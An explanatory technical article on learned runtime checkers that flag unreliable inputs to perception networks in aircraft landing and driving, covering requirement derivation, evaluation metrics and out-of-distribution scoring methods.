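# Learned checkers that screen inputs to safety-critical perception

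## What a learned checker does and where it sits

Cars, aircraft and robots use neural networks for perception, the task of interpreting camera images and other sensor data to find, for example, the lane, a pedestrian or the runway. A perception network that is right on nearly every input can still be badly wrong on a few, and those few errors may be too many for a moving vehicle. One remedy is to add a second learned component, the checker, which examines each input, or the result that the perception network (the main model) produces from it, before the system acts. The checker either accepts the case or flags it. When it flags a case, the system switches to a fallback, such as using another sensor, slowing down, stopping or asking a human operator. Researchers also call such components monitors, supervisors, guards or safety cages.

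A checker can fail in two ways. It misses when it accepts a case the main model gets wrong, and it raises a false alarm when it flags a case the main model gets right. Flagging every case would eliminate misses but would also stop the system from doing anything.

### A camera that finds the runway

Aircraft landing is one example. *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public dataset of runway images, reports that existing landing aids are expensive to install and maintain and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle. A camera could also serve as a backup when GPS or the airport's instrument landing system degrades, which is the use considered in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026).

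*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design. The network receives a small crop of the camera image and outputs the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. The system already has the real-world coordinates of those corners, so it can use geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the pixel positions.

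Nobody writes rules telling the network what a corner looks like. The researchers took 10,093 images with the corners already marked, and a training procedure adjusted the network's internal weights, step by step, to reduce a penalty called the loss. For each coordinate the network outputs a position μ and also a standard deviation σ, its estimate of its own likely error. If y is the true position, the loss for that coordinate is, up to a constant,

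$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma .$$

The fraction penalises errors that are large relative to σ, and the logarithm penalises large σ, so the network can't minimise the loss by reporting a huge σ everywhere. The trained networks performed well on held-out images from the same dataset, with mean errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels and reported uncertainties that roughly matched the real errors.

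A vision-based landing system must locate the runway precisely in the image. From several kilometres out, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated aircraft position off by hundreds of metres (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*).

The formula also shows how a network can be confidently wrong. It includes only training images, so it does not determine what μ or σ should be on an image of another kind. The network will still output both, computed from whichever learned patterns the image triggers. Since μ and σ come from the same internal features, whatever distorts one can leave the other looking normal. In one example from the 2025 work, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Networks that sort images into classes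 have a similar problem. Their confidence scores usually come from a function called softmax, which rescales the outputs to add up to one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that this is a normalisation and does not guarantee that a score of 0.99 means 99% reliability.

Two kinds of input cause particular concern. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the main model's training data. For example, a camera that has drifted out of focus produces images blurrier than any in the training set, even on an ordinary approach to an ordinary airport. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, altered runway images with seven attack algorithms.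 One of these, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts the pixel slightly in that direction, which a person may not notice. The attacks considerably reduced the accuracy of the existing runway detectors in their comparison. Attackers can also alter the scene itself, for instance by painting lines on a road that a car's network reads as a lane.

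### The path of one image

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a chain of checks around a runway detector. Following one image through the chain shows where a checker fits.

After the camera takes a picture and before any network runs, the system compares the aircraft's position and attitude, from GPS-like and inertial sensors, with the range of approaches it was designed to handle. If the aircraft is within range, a second check computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags the image if any of these falls in the extreme tails of the training values. An image that passes goes to the main model, which draws a box around the runway. A last check compares the numbers in the network's final layer with the ranges they occupied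 when the network was right during training. If they fit, the box goes on to the position calculation. If any check fails, the system discards the image or the result.

Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies don't cover what happens after the checker flags an input. Handing control to a human can be dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. An aircraft on approach cannot brake to a halt. If the camera is in use because GPS has failed, GPS can't serve as the fallback or as the position source for the opening check.

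### Before, beside and after the main model

The information a checker receives depends on where it sits in this chain. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for monitoring of the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation.

A checker placed before the main model receives only the input. It can recognise a dirty lens, a noisy sensor or unusual light before the main model has computed anything. Some designs use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one. An input checker has no information about how the main model handles an image, so it would flag the same images if the main model were replaced with a better or worse one.

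A checker can sit beside the main model and read its hidden layers while it processes an image. One established technique records the range of each neuron's activity over the training set and flags values outside that range. Valentin and colleagues (2026) built a more selective checker. They decomposed the landing network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns, some of which track runway edges and markings, and trained a small classifier to judge from the active patterns whether the network had found enough of the runway to work with. About 34 patterns were enough. Given one crop containing the runway and one missing the runway's corners, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 96% of the time. This is easier than detecting that the network has misread a clearly visible runway, but it addresses a real danger, because an image can look valid and the output can be numerically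 confident while the features that should support that output are absent.

A checker placed after the main model examines the model's output. It can apply a threshold to the confidence score or look for inconsistencies over time, such as an object that appears and disappears between video frames. Such checkers need little computation and no access to the network's interior, but they inherit the network's overconfidence. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) emphasise this limitation in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey that found no single type of monitor that covers every risk. If the vehicle has a second sensor, a checker can compare the two, for example by testing whether the camera network's outlines agree with distances from a laser scanner. This comparison helps with shapes and positions but hardly at all with categories, such as what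 a traffic sign means.

Some detectors are part of the main model, and others are separate algorithms around it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call the first kind filters and the second wrappers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A filter saves computation, but its performance is tightly coupled to the main model's. The checkers discussed here are wrappers.

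### Three targets that overlap

A checker's position determines what it can read, but what it should look for is a separate question. Dario and colleagues distinguish three possible targets, which the literature often conflates.

One kind of input a learned checker screens for is one outside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions the system is meant to work in. For one runway detector, the ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings and fully in view, clear daylight without fog or rain, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. An aircraft in the cone is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Published landing systems rarely set out their ODD in detail, according to *LARD 2.0* (2026).

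A checker can also target inputs that the ODD permits but that differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues use "OOD" only for such inputs, a narrower meaning than the usual one.

The remaining target is an input on which this particular model is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, named such inputs out-of-model-scope. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) the correct one, the model's scope is the set

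$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and a perfect checker flags exactly the inputs outside it. Train a different network and the set changes. (Valentin and colleagues use the same term in 2026 for something else, an input whose runway features fail to show up inside the network.)

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences among the three with a hypothetical traffic sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but so few training images contain it that the model may never learn it. The model may also fail to recognize a third sign that appears often enough in the training data, because it didn't learn that sign under the settings that gave the best overall score.

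Real training data can also extend beyond the ODD. When Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 LARD training images with their own ODD, only 7,868, about 64%, fell inside. They removed the rest so that the detector would not be trained on thousands of views its designers had ruled out.

Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs of animals and vehicles to show that unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. Their classifier got 94% of the originals right, 80% after moderate brightening and 38% at the strongest setting. It still recognised a washed-out cat at the strongest setting, but misclassified a frog in an unaltered photograph. A flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs would therefore raise a false alarm on the cat and miss the error on the frog. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that the finished model usually gets some of its training images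 wrong too, even though they are in-distribution by definition.

Adversarial inputs are harder to classify as in-distribution or OOD. Dario and colleagues count them among errors on in-distribution data, since the altered image looks the same to a human. Guérin and colleagues report that the detection literature commonly treats them as a kind of OOD input, and Li and colleagues built their defence on the premise that clean and altered images follow different distributions. Each view fits some attacks. A faint change to the pixels leaves brightness and edges almost untouched, while a garish printed patch on a road sign is plainly unusual. A successful attack makes the model err, so the input is always outside the model's scope, whichever view one takes.

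### Where simple rules run out

Safety engineers used monitors long before they used neural networks, and many of those monitors are a line or two of logic. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. Both are physical quantities, so an engineer can derive the limit from the robot's speed and brakes, and an inspector can test it with a box and a tape measure. The approach-cone check on the aircraft is the same sort of rule, which is why Dario and colleagues think such monitors can be verified and certified.

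A learned checker uses data to set the boundary between inputs it accepts and inputs it rejects. Sometimes that boundary is still easy to understand, as with the brightness limits in the runway experiment. But when the checker uses an autoencoder, or activation ranges for hundreds of neurons, nobody can list in advance which scenes it will accept.

Engineers would use a simple rule instead of a learned checker if they could, but some checks can't be written as simple rules. For example, a car's automatic emergency braking should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. The laser can detect an object but not identify it, so a car that relied on the laser alone would stop for everything. The camera image contains the information needed to identify the object, but no rule about raw pixel values can define "pedestrian". Checking whether the main model has missed a person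 therefore requires another way to find people in images, which in practice means another network.

Runways are a favourable case because their shape is known. The 2025 system of Valentin and colleagues uses a check borrowed from satellite navigation. It computes the aircraft position that best fits the four predicted corners, projects the true runway back into the image from that position, and measures the mismatch. With the far end 184 metres out of place, no position fits, and the check flags the result. But if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can match the runway as seen from a different position, and the mismatch vanishes. The check also weights each mismatch using the network's own uncertainty estimate, σ. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) extends the geometric approach to compute bounds on the position error. At one kilometre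 from the runway, the bound along the flight path shrinks from over 400 metres with four reference points to about 32 metres with twenty. The geometric rule is sound, but it depends on a learned detector, so engineers must bound how often the detector misplaces a point and validate its uncertainty estimates before using the position bounds in operation.

A learned checker tends to share the weaknesses of the model it checks. If it was trained on the same images as the main model, its training data has the same gaps. If it reads the main model's hidden layers, anything that corrupts those layers also corrupts the checker's input. In the runway experiment, the check on internal features caught few of the errors caused by heavy image noise. Using a separate network creates a different problem, because two networks trained on the same data may not learn the same features. An autoencoder may easily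 reconstruct an image that the main model can't interpret correctly.

It is also hard to measure how well a learned checker works. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) contrasts it with a simple location check, using the example of a component approved only for Germany. If half of all uses outside the approved conditions happen outside Germany, and the location check catches 99% of those, it catches 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of all such uses. Anyone can dispute either assumption. The same calculation can't be done for a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. Developers can measure its false alarms on ordinary data and compare it with other detectors on test sets, but neither result shows what share of real failures it would catch in operation.

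## State what the checker must catch, and how often

Engineers have to work out how high a checker's detection rate needs to be before they measure it. Catching 95% of errors may be enough for one vehicle but far too little for another, depending on how often the main model errs, how often an error hurts someone, and how much harm is tolerable. They therefore start from a tolerable accident rate and work back to the detection rate the checker needs.

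### From an accident to a detection rate

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes the usual method. A team of specialists applies prompt words such as "too much", "too little" and "no" to the system's intended behaviour and asks what each deviation could lead to. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram that connects component failures through AND and OR gates to the accident at the top. Once a tolerable probability is set for the accident, the team can work down the tree and give each component, including the perception network, its share.

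Law and custom set the tolerable probability. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and British practice is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". For self-driving cars, researchers have studied targets from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer.

Suppose the accident is a car hitting a pedestrian whom its camera network failed to detect. Let T be the tolerable number of such accidents per hour, r the number of times per hour that the network misses a pedestrian in the car's path, h the share of those errors that end in a collision if nothing intervenes, and d the checker's detection rate. If the fallback always works, accidents happen at the rate r h (1 − d), so the checker needs

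$$d \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{T}{r\,h}.$$

In an invented example, the network misses one such pedestrian every 100,000 hours, one miss in ten ends in a collision, and the tolerable rate is one collision every ten million hours. Without a checker, there would be one collision every million hours, which is ten times the tolerable rate. The checker must therefore catch 90% of the misses if the fallback always prevents the collision, or about 94.7% if the fallback works 95% of the time. If the fallback works less than 90% of the time, even a checker that catches every miss can't meet the tolerable rate.

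False alarms can also cause crashes, which count toward T. If one needless emergency stop in a million causes an equally serious crash, and the engineers reserve half of T for such crashes, the car may brake needlessly at most once every 20 hours. That leaves half of T for missed pedestrians, which raises the required detection rate from 90% to 95%, even with a perfect fallback.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to get. The error rate has to describe real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* defines it as

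$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x being the next input in operation. A test set with too many sunny mornings gives a different λ.

The share of errors that are harmful is no easier to determine. Mistaking a red light for green is dangerous, while mistaking green for red mostly causes a delay. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which an obstacle detector's errors endangered a car only at certain speeds and distances. They recommend using the hazard analysis to find such situations and building monitors for them, which they had not yet seen done for learned perception. The detection rate in the formula is therefore the rate for harmful errors. A checker that catches 95% of all errors could still be useless here if the 5% it misses are the errors involving pedestrians.

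*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* does the same division for a misplaced runway. Its worked example limits the probability of an undetected, dangerously wrong position to 10⁻⁵ and allots half of that, 5 × 10⁻⁶, to undetected faults in the runway corners. Each of the four corners has an assumed fault probability of 10⁻⁴, so the total is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁶ by this total shows that the check may miss about 1.2% of faults. A separate limit on the probability of false alarms, also 10⁻⁵, sets the threshold.

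With both limits fixed, the researchers calculate the largest corner fault that the checker would still miss 1.2% of the time and convert it into metres of position error. For four corners, this gives the bound of over 400 metres. If the bound exceeds what the operation can tolerate, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments. The whole calculation depends on the fault rate of 10⁻⁴, which is a guess. Networks that locate runway corners have no historical fault records like those for navigation satellites. If the true rate were ten times higher, the permitted share of misses would shrink at least tenfold.

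A hazard analysis can also show that flagging an input is itself dangerous. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. They rated both misleading steering corrections and the loss of all corrections as catastrophic. An input filter that rejects a bad image prevents a misleading correction, but leaves the aircraft with no correction unless another camera still supplies a usable one. Such a system therefore needs a limit on how often all three filters reject their images at the same time, as they might in low sun.

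### How soon the flag must come

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 14 metres to stop when braking hard. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car can travel about 16 metres before it must brake. The camera, main model, checker and fallback therefore have about 1.2 seconds in total, or eleven frames at 10 frames a second. A checker that waits for five suspicious frames in a row uses nearly half of that time.

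The requirement should therefore count encounters with pedestrians, and count a catch only if the flag comes early enough. Per-frame miss rates are hard to convert to per-encounter rates because consecutive frames look alike, and whatever hid the error in one frame will probably hide it in the next. A checker that misses 5% of frames does not get eleven independent tries at each pedestrian.

A time limit given in cycles needs a stated cycle time. For the runway system, Paul and colleagues require the flight computer to announce a failure when the corrections from all three cameras disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At ten cycles a second, this takes one second. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were recorded, it takes ten seconds, and an aircraft rolling at 40 metres a second would travel 400 metres before the announcement.

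### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that connect a checker to its effect on the vehicle. They score what happens after the system acts on an input x. The safety return R^S(x) adds up how safe the following moments are, and the mission return R^M(x) adds up how much of its job the system gets done. Write f for the main model alone, (f, m) for the main model with its checker, and f* for an imaginary model that is always right. Averaging over the inputs that occur in the operational design domain,

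$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\big],\\
\text{residual hazard} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\big],\\
\text{availability cost} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Safety gain is the danger the checker removes, and residual hazard is the danger that remains. Together they equal the danger of running the main model unchecked. Availability cost is the useful work lost because of the checker.

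Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a car in traffic, so evaluators use a labelled test set and a simpler score. The simplest scoring gives a safety return of 0 when the model is wrong and the checker accepts, a mission return of 0 when the model is right and the checker flags, and 1 otherwise. If e is the share of inputs on which the main model is wrong and a is the false-alarm rate, the three measures become

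$$\text{SG} = e\,d, \qquad \text{RH} = e\,(1-d), \qquad \text{AC} = (1-e)\,a.$$

Guerin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with altered lighting in part of the test images. A checker built on an autoencoder had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. A checker built on the classifier's own features had 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154. The second looks like a cautious option that does less and costs less. But the classifier was wrong on about 32.5% of the images, and dividing through shows that this checker flagged 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. Flagging at random would have done as well. The autoencoder flagged 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones, which is better than chance but not by much. (Both were deliberately simple, since the aim was to demonstrate the measures.)

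This simple scoring doesn't count justified flags against availability. If the main model is wrong on a fifth of its inputs, a perfect checker scores zero on both residual hazard and availability cost, yet the vehicle spends a fifth of its time on the fallback. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, makes the general point that even a perfect monitor guarantees only that failures are detected, not that the system does its job. The main model therefore needs an error limit too.

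### A million frames

Errors are rare in any system worth deploying, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught errors. Suppose a camera takes 10 frames a second and the main model makes 100 errors in a million frames, which is just under 28 hours of driving. A checker with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 95 of those errors and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or one every 10 seconds on average.

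| Outcome | Per million frames | Per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error, flagged (catch) | 95 | 3.4 |
| Error, accepted (miss) | 5 | 0.18 |
| Correct result, flagged (false alarm) | 9,999 | 360 |
| Correct result, accepted | 989,901 | 35,636 |

Of 10,094 flags, 95 (0.94%) are real. The car gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average and a real alarm about every 18 minutes. In practice false alarms cluster, since one stretch of glare can trigger dozens in a row, but no driver would put up with a car that braked even once per cluster. To make half the flags real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one correct frame in 10,500. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about one in 36,000.

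Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't show this problem. The checker in the table has an accuracy of 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.99% of a checker that catches nothing because it accepts every frame.

Research papers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most checkers give each input a suspicion score and flag any input that scores above a threshold. Varying the threshold traces this curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct result, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The 96% ranking success of the runway-pattern classifier in the landing network is this kind of figure.

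AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors across datasets but can't be used to count alarms. It also averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that nobody would accept. Suppose checker A ranks 80% of the errors above every correct result and the rest at random among the correct results, while checker B ranks all the errors at random among the most suspicious fifth of correct results. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. If the vehicle can tolerate a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, A catches 80% of the errors and B catches 0.5%.

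### Counting errors or counting accidents

Even the right rates can mislead if the scoring treats every error alike, as Guerin and colleagues showed in a driving simulator. In their scene, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an emergency brake relied on a standard object detector. The checker stopped the car if it flagged low image contrast or detections that were inconsistent from frame to frame. They ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, rain, dropped pixels and other disturbances.

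The checker looked good when it was scored on detector errors. It caught about three quarters of them, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When it was scored on what happened to the car and the pedestrian, safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075 and availability cost was 0.800. About 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the checker, and it prevented half of those accidents, roughly four out of eight. It also removed 80% of the driving time, because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A real car would have done worse, because the simulated one stopped instantly.

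The other example was a drone that has lost its position and must choose a landing spot in a city. Its checker re-examined each candidate spot at full resolution and rejected any that seemed to contain a road or building. The checker had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when judged spot by spot on 420 images, but a gain of only 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212 when judged by where the drone would finally land. If the checker rejects a good spot, there may be no other, and the drone then opens its parachute wherever it is. The safety gain was negative in some images.

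So the simple formulas are fine for a first estimate, but the requirement should use a score based on what the vehicle does next. Some later work on driving has adopted the three measures, including *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which uses them to benchmark a fuzzy-logic monitor.

### Unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for errors

Many developers build their checkers to detect OOD inputs and hope that these include most of the inputs the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested this hope in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, using three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). They treated each collection's own test images as familiar and paired them with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets showed objects from classes the network had never learned, three contained familiar images that had been brightened, blurred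 or pixelated, and three contained images altered by standard attack algorithms. With two network designs, this made 54 test scenarios.

The researchers then built a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, with an AUROC of 1, by reading off which set each image came from. Yet in the 18 scenarios with new classes, its median detection rate for the network's actual errors was below 93%. It missed the rest because they were on familiar images, which it always accepted. It did worse on the altered and attacked images, where it also flagged many that the network had classified correctly. Guérin and colleagues therefore warn that good out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety.

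The 93% is probably higher than the detector would achieve in operation, because a test set of this kind contains a far larger share of unfamiliar images than a vehicle would meet. Suppose that in operation one input in 10,000 shows an unknown class and the network errs on one familiar input in 1,000. A million inputs then contain 100 errors on unknown classes and about 1,000 on familiar ones, so the perfect detector catches about 9% of the errors.

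The choice of target also changed which checker looked best. Of the six published methods the researchers compared, an activation-range checker called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. The researchers also found an easy way to improve a simplified Outside-the-Box, by fitting it without the training images that the network had misclassified. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a checker that learns what is normal from all 50,000 learns to accept images like those. Leaving out such images raised the average detection rate across the scenarios from 75% to 77% and left precision, the share of flags that are real, at about 68%.

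The checker should still flag novel inputs. When an object belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on, the network can't be right, so every flag from the perfect detector in the new-class scenarios was justified. In operation, there are no correct answers to compare against, and Paul and colleagues note that it is usually impossible to tell at runtime whether the network's output for a never-seen input is correct. EASA and Daedalean call novelty detection essential because a network's measured error rate carries over to operation only if the operational inputs come from the same distribution as the test data. A novelty flag indicates that this condition may have failed and the measured rate may no longer apply, even if that particular answer is right.

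Guérin and colleagues reply that developers have labels when they test, so they can count errors directly, and that the tests should include unfamiliar images. This seems right, and it is compatible with the case for novelty detection. A checker can use unfamiliarity as one of its signals, and it may be the only signal for kinds of failure that nobody has examples of. The requirement should still be set in terms of errors wherever labels are available.

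### When someone chooses the input

The error rate λ is an average over the inputs encountered in operation. An attacker chooses the input, so its frequency can't be estimated from past driving. Suppose a checker catches 95% of a large collection of adversarial stickers for stop signs. An attacker with a copy of the system can test designs before using any on the road. If each design has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a hundred tries give a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then put that sticker on a sign, where it will affect every passing car that runs the same software.

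A requirement for attacks therefore has to replace the average over changes with the worst change the attacker can find:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbf{1}\{\,f(x+\delta)\ \text{is wrong and}\ m\ \text{accepts}\ x+\delta\,\}\Big].$$

Here x is an ordinary scene, δ is the alteration and Δ is the set of permitted alterations. The value depends heavily on Δ, which could contain all pixel shifts too small to see, or all patterns that can be printed on a 20-centimetre sticker. Δ must also exclude alterations that change the correct answer, such as a sticker that covers the whole sign, because the network is not wrong to miss a sign that is fully hidden.

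Whether an attacker can find the maximum depends on the attacker's knowledge and access. Someone who has the weights of both networks can search for an image that deceives them together. Someone who knows only the main model may produce images that the checker flags easily. Access covers how many attempts the attacker can make and whether they can alter the digital image or only put objects in front of the camera. The claim "the checker detects 95% of attacks" can't be tested unless it states these conditions, since a stronger attacker may bring the figure to zero.

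Existing specifications and experiments often leave open what the checker must catch. Paul and colleagues require training data that covers all known "non-adversarial" variations, so a separate requirement would have to cover attacks. Guérin and colleagues ran their three attack algorithms with a software library's default settings, so their results don't cover an attacker who adapts to the checker. Ferreira and colleagues expect attacks to fool general-purpose monitors, and they recommend specific ones.

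A testable requirement for the stop sign might assume an attacker who has the weights of both networks, can test 10,000 designs, and can use one printed sticker up to 20 centimetres across. The system passes if the best sticker gets a wrong reading past the checker on no more than 1% of daylight approaches, measured while the car still has time to stop. The likelihood of such an attack is a separate judgement, and a low number of past attacks is weak evidence that future ones are unlikely, because a working design can be published and copied.

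## Build a checker for unfamiliar inputs

Checkers for unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in where their suspicion score comes from. It can come from the main model's output or hidden layers, from a second network trained on the same images, or from a large network that someone else trained on far more images. Many of these methods have open-source code, for instance in the library described in *pytorch-ood* (Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier, 2026). Choosing among them requires some knowledge of which unfamiliar inputs each score misses.

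### Scores from the main model's output

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. Softmax rescales the logits z₁, z₂ and so on as follows:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The simplest checker flags an input if the network's highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is low. This needs no extra training and almost no computation, but it can easily miss unfamiliar inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

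Dividing every logit by a constant T above 1 before applying softmax makes the probabilities more even. With T = 3 and a cutoff of 0.6, the digit reader rejected many of the clothing images and did about as well on digits as before. Cheng and colleagues cite their experiment as an example of poor test design, because clothing images were the only unfamiliar inputs in it.

Softmax also discards information. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities exactly as they were, although large logits may mean that the network has found strong evidence for something. The energy score keeps that information:

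$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T} .$$

The checker flags inputs with high energy. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10. Another variant uses the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is largest when all the probabilities are equal.

All these scores measure how clearly the network favours one of its own classes, not how familiar the image is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show the difference on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some photographs contain objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their class is justified. Output scores barely separated these from pictures of objects outside all 1,000 classes (an AUROC of about 0.6). Striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, scored just like ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, thresholds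 that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Some developers train several networks and look at how far they disagree. If Θ stands for the weights of a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, and H for entropy, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p)\big] + I(Y;\Theta).$$

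The term E[H(p)] is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and I(Y;Θ) is their disagreement, which should rise on unfamiliar images. But with more training data, fewer sets of weights fit the data, so disagreement shrinks on all images, including unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues gave more data to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single network.

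### Distances between features

The layer before the logits holds a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, the features h(x), which summarise the image. A feature-distance checker compares them with the features of the training images. The best-known version computes a mean μ_c for each class c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

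$$d^2(x) = \min_c\; (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also catches cases where two neurons each have an ordinary value but the two values never occurred together in training.

A nearest-neighbour checker makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new input's features to, say, the fifth closest stored example. Storing 2,048 features for each of 1.2 million images, at four bytes a feature, takes about 10 gigabytes, whereas the Mahalanobis means and covariance matrix for 1,000 classes take about 25 megabytes.

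A small invented example shows how a feature distance can catch what softmax misses. Suppose a network sorts road users into cars and pedestrians using two features, h₁ and h₂. In training, cars cluster around (2, 0) and pedestrians around (−2, 0). Within each class, h₁ and h₂ vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Only h₁ separates the classes, so the network learns the logits 2h₁ for cars and −2h₁ for pedestrians and gives h₂ no weight.

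A fallen tree, which the network has never met, then produces the features (2, 4). The logits are 4 and −4, so

$$p_{\text{car}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} \approx 0.9997, \qquad d^2 = \min\left(\frac{0^2}{1}+\frac{4^2}{0.25},\; \frac{4^2}{1}+\frac{4^2}{0.25}\right) = 64 .$$

If the features follow a normal distribution, 99% of cars have a squared distance below 9.21 from the car mean. A checker with that threshold flags the tree, while the softmax checker accepts it as a car. An ordinary car at (1, 0.5) has a squared distance of only 2, but its softmax confidence is 0.982, lower than the tree's. Energy also makes the tree look more familiar than the car, since with T = 1 it is about −4 for the tree and −2 for the car.

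If the tree's features had been (2, 0), the distance would have been zero and both checkers would have accepted it. This can happen in practice because training rewards a network only for features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

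Having too many features also makes detection worse. An unfamiliar image may differ from familiar ones in only a few directions out of hundreds, and the others add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to pick the useful directions, AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. A developer can't do this in advance, and directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

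### Boxes around activations

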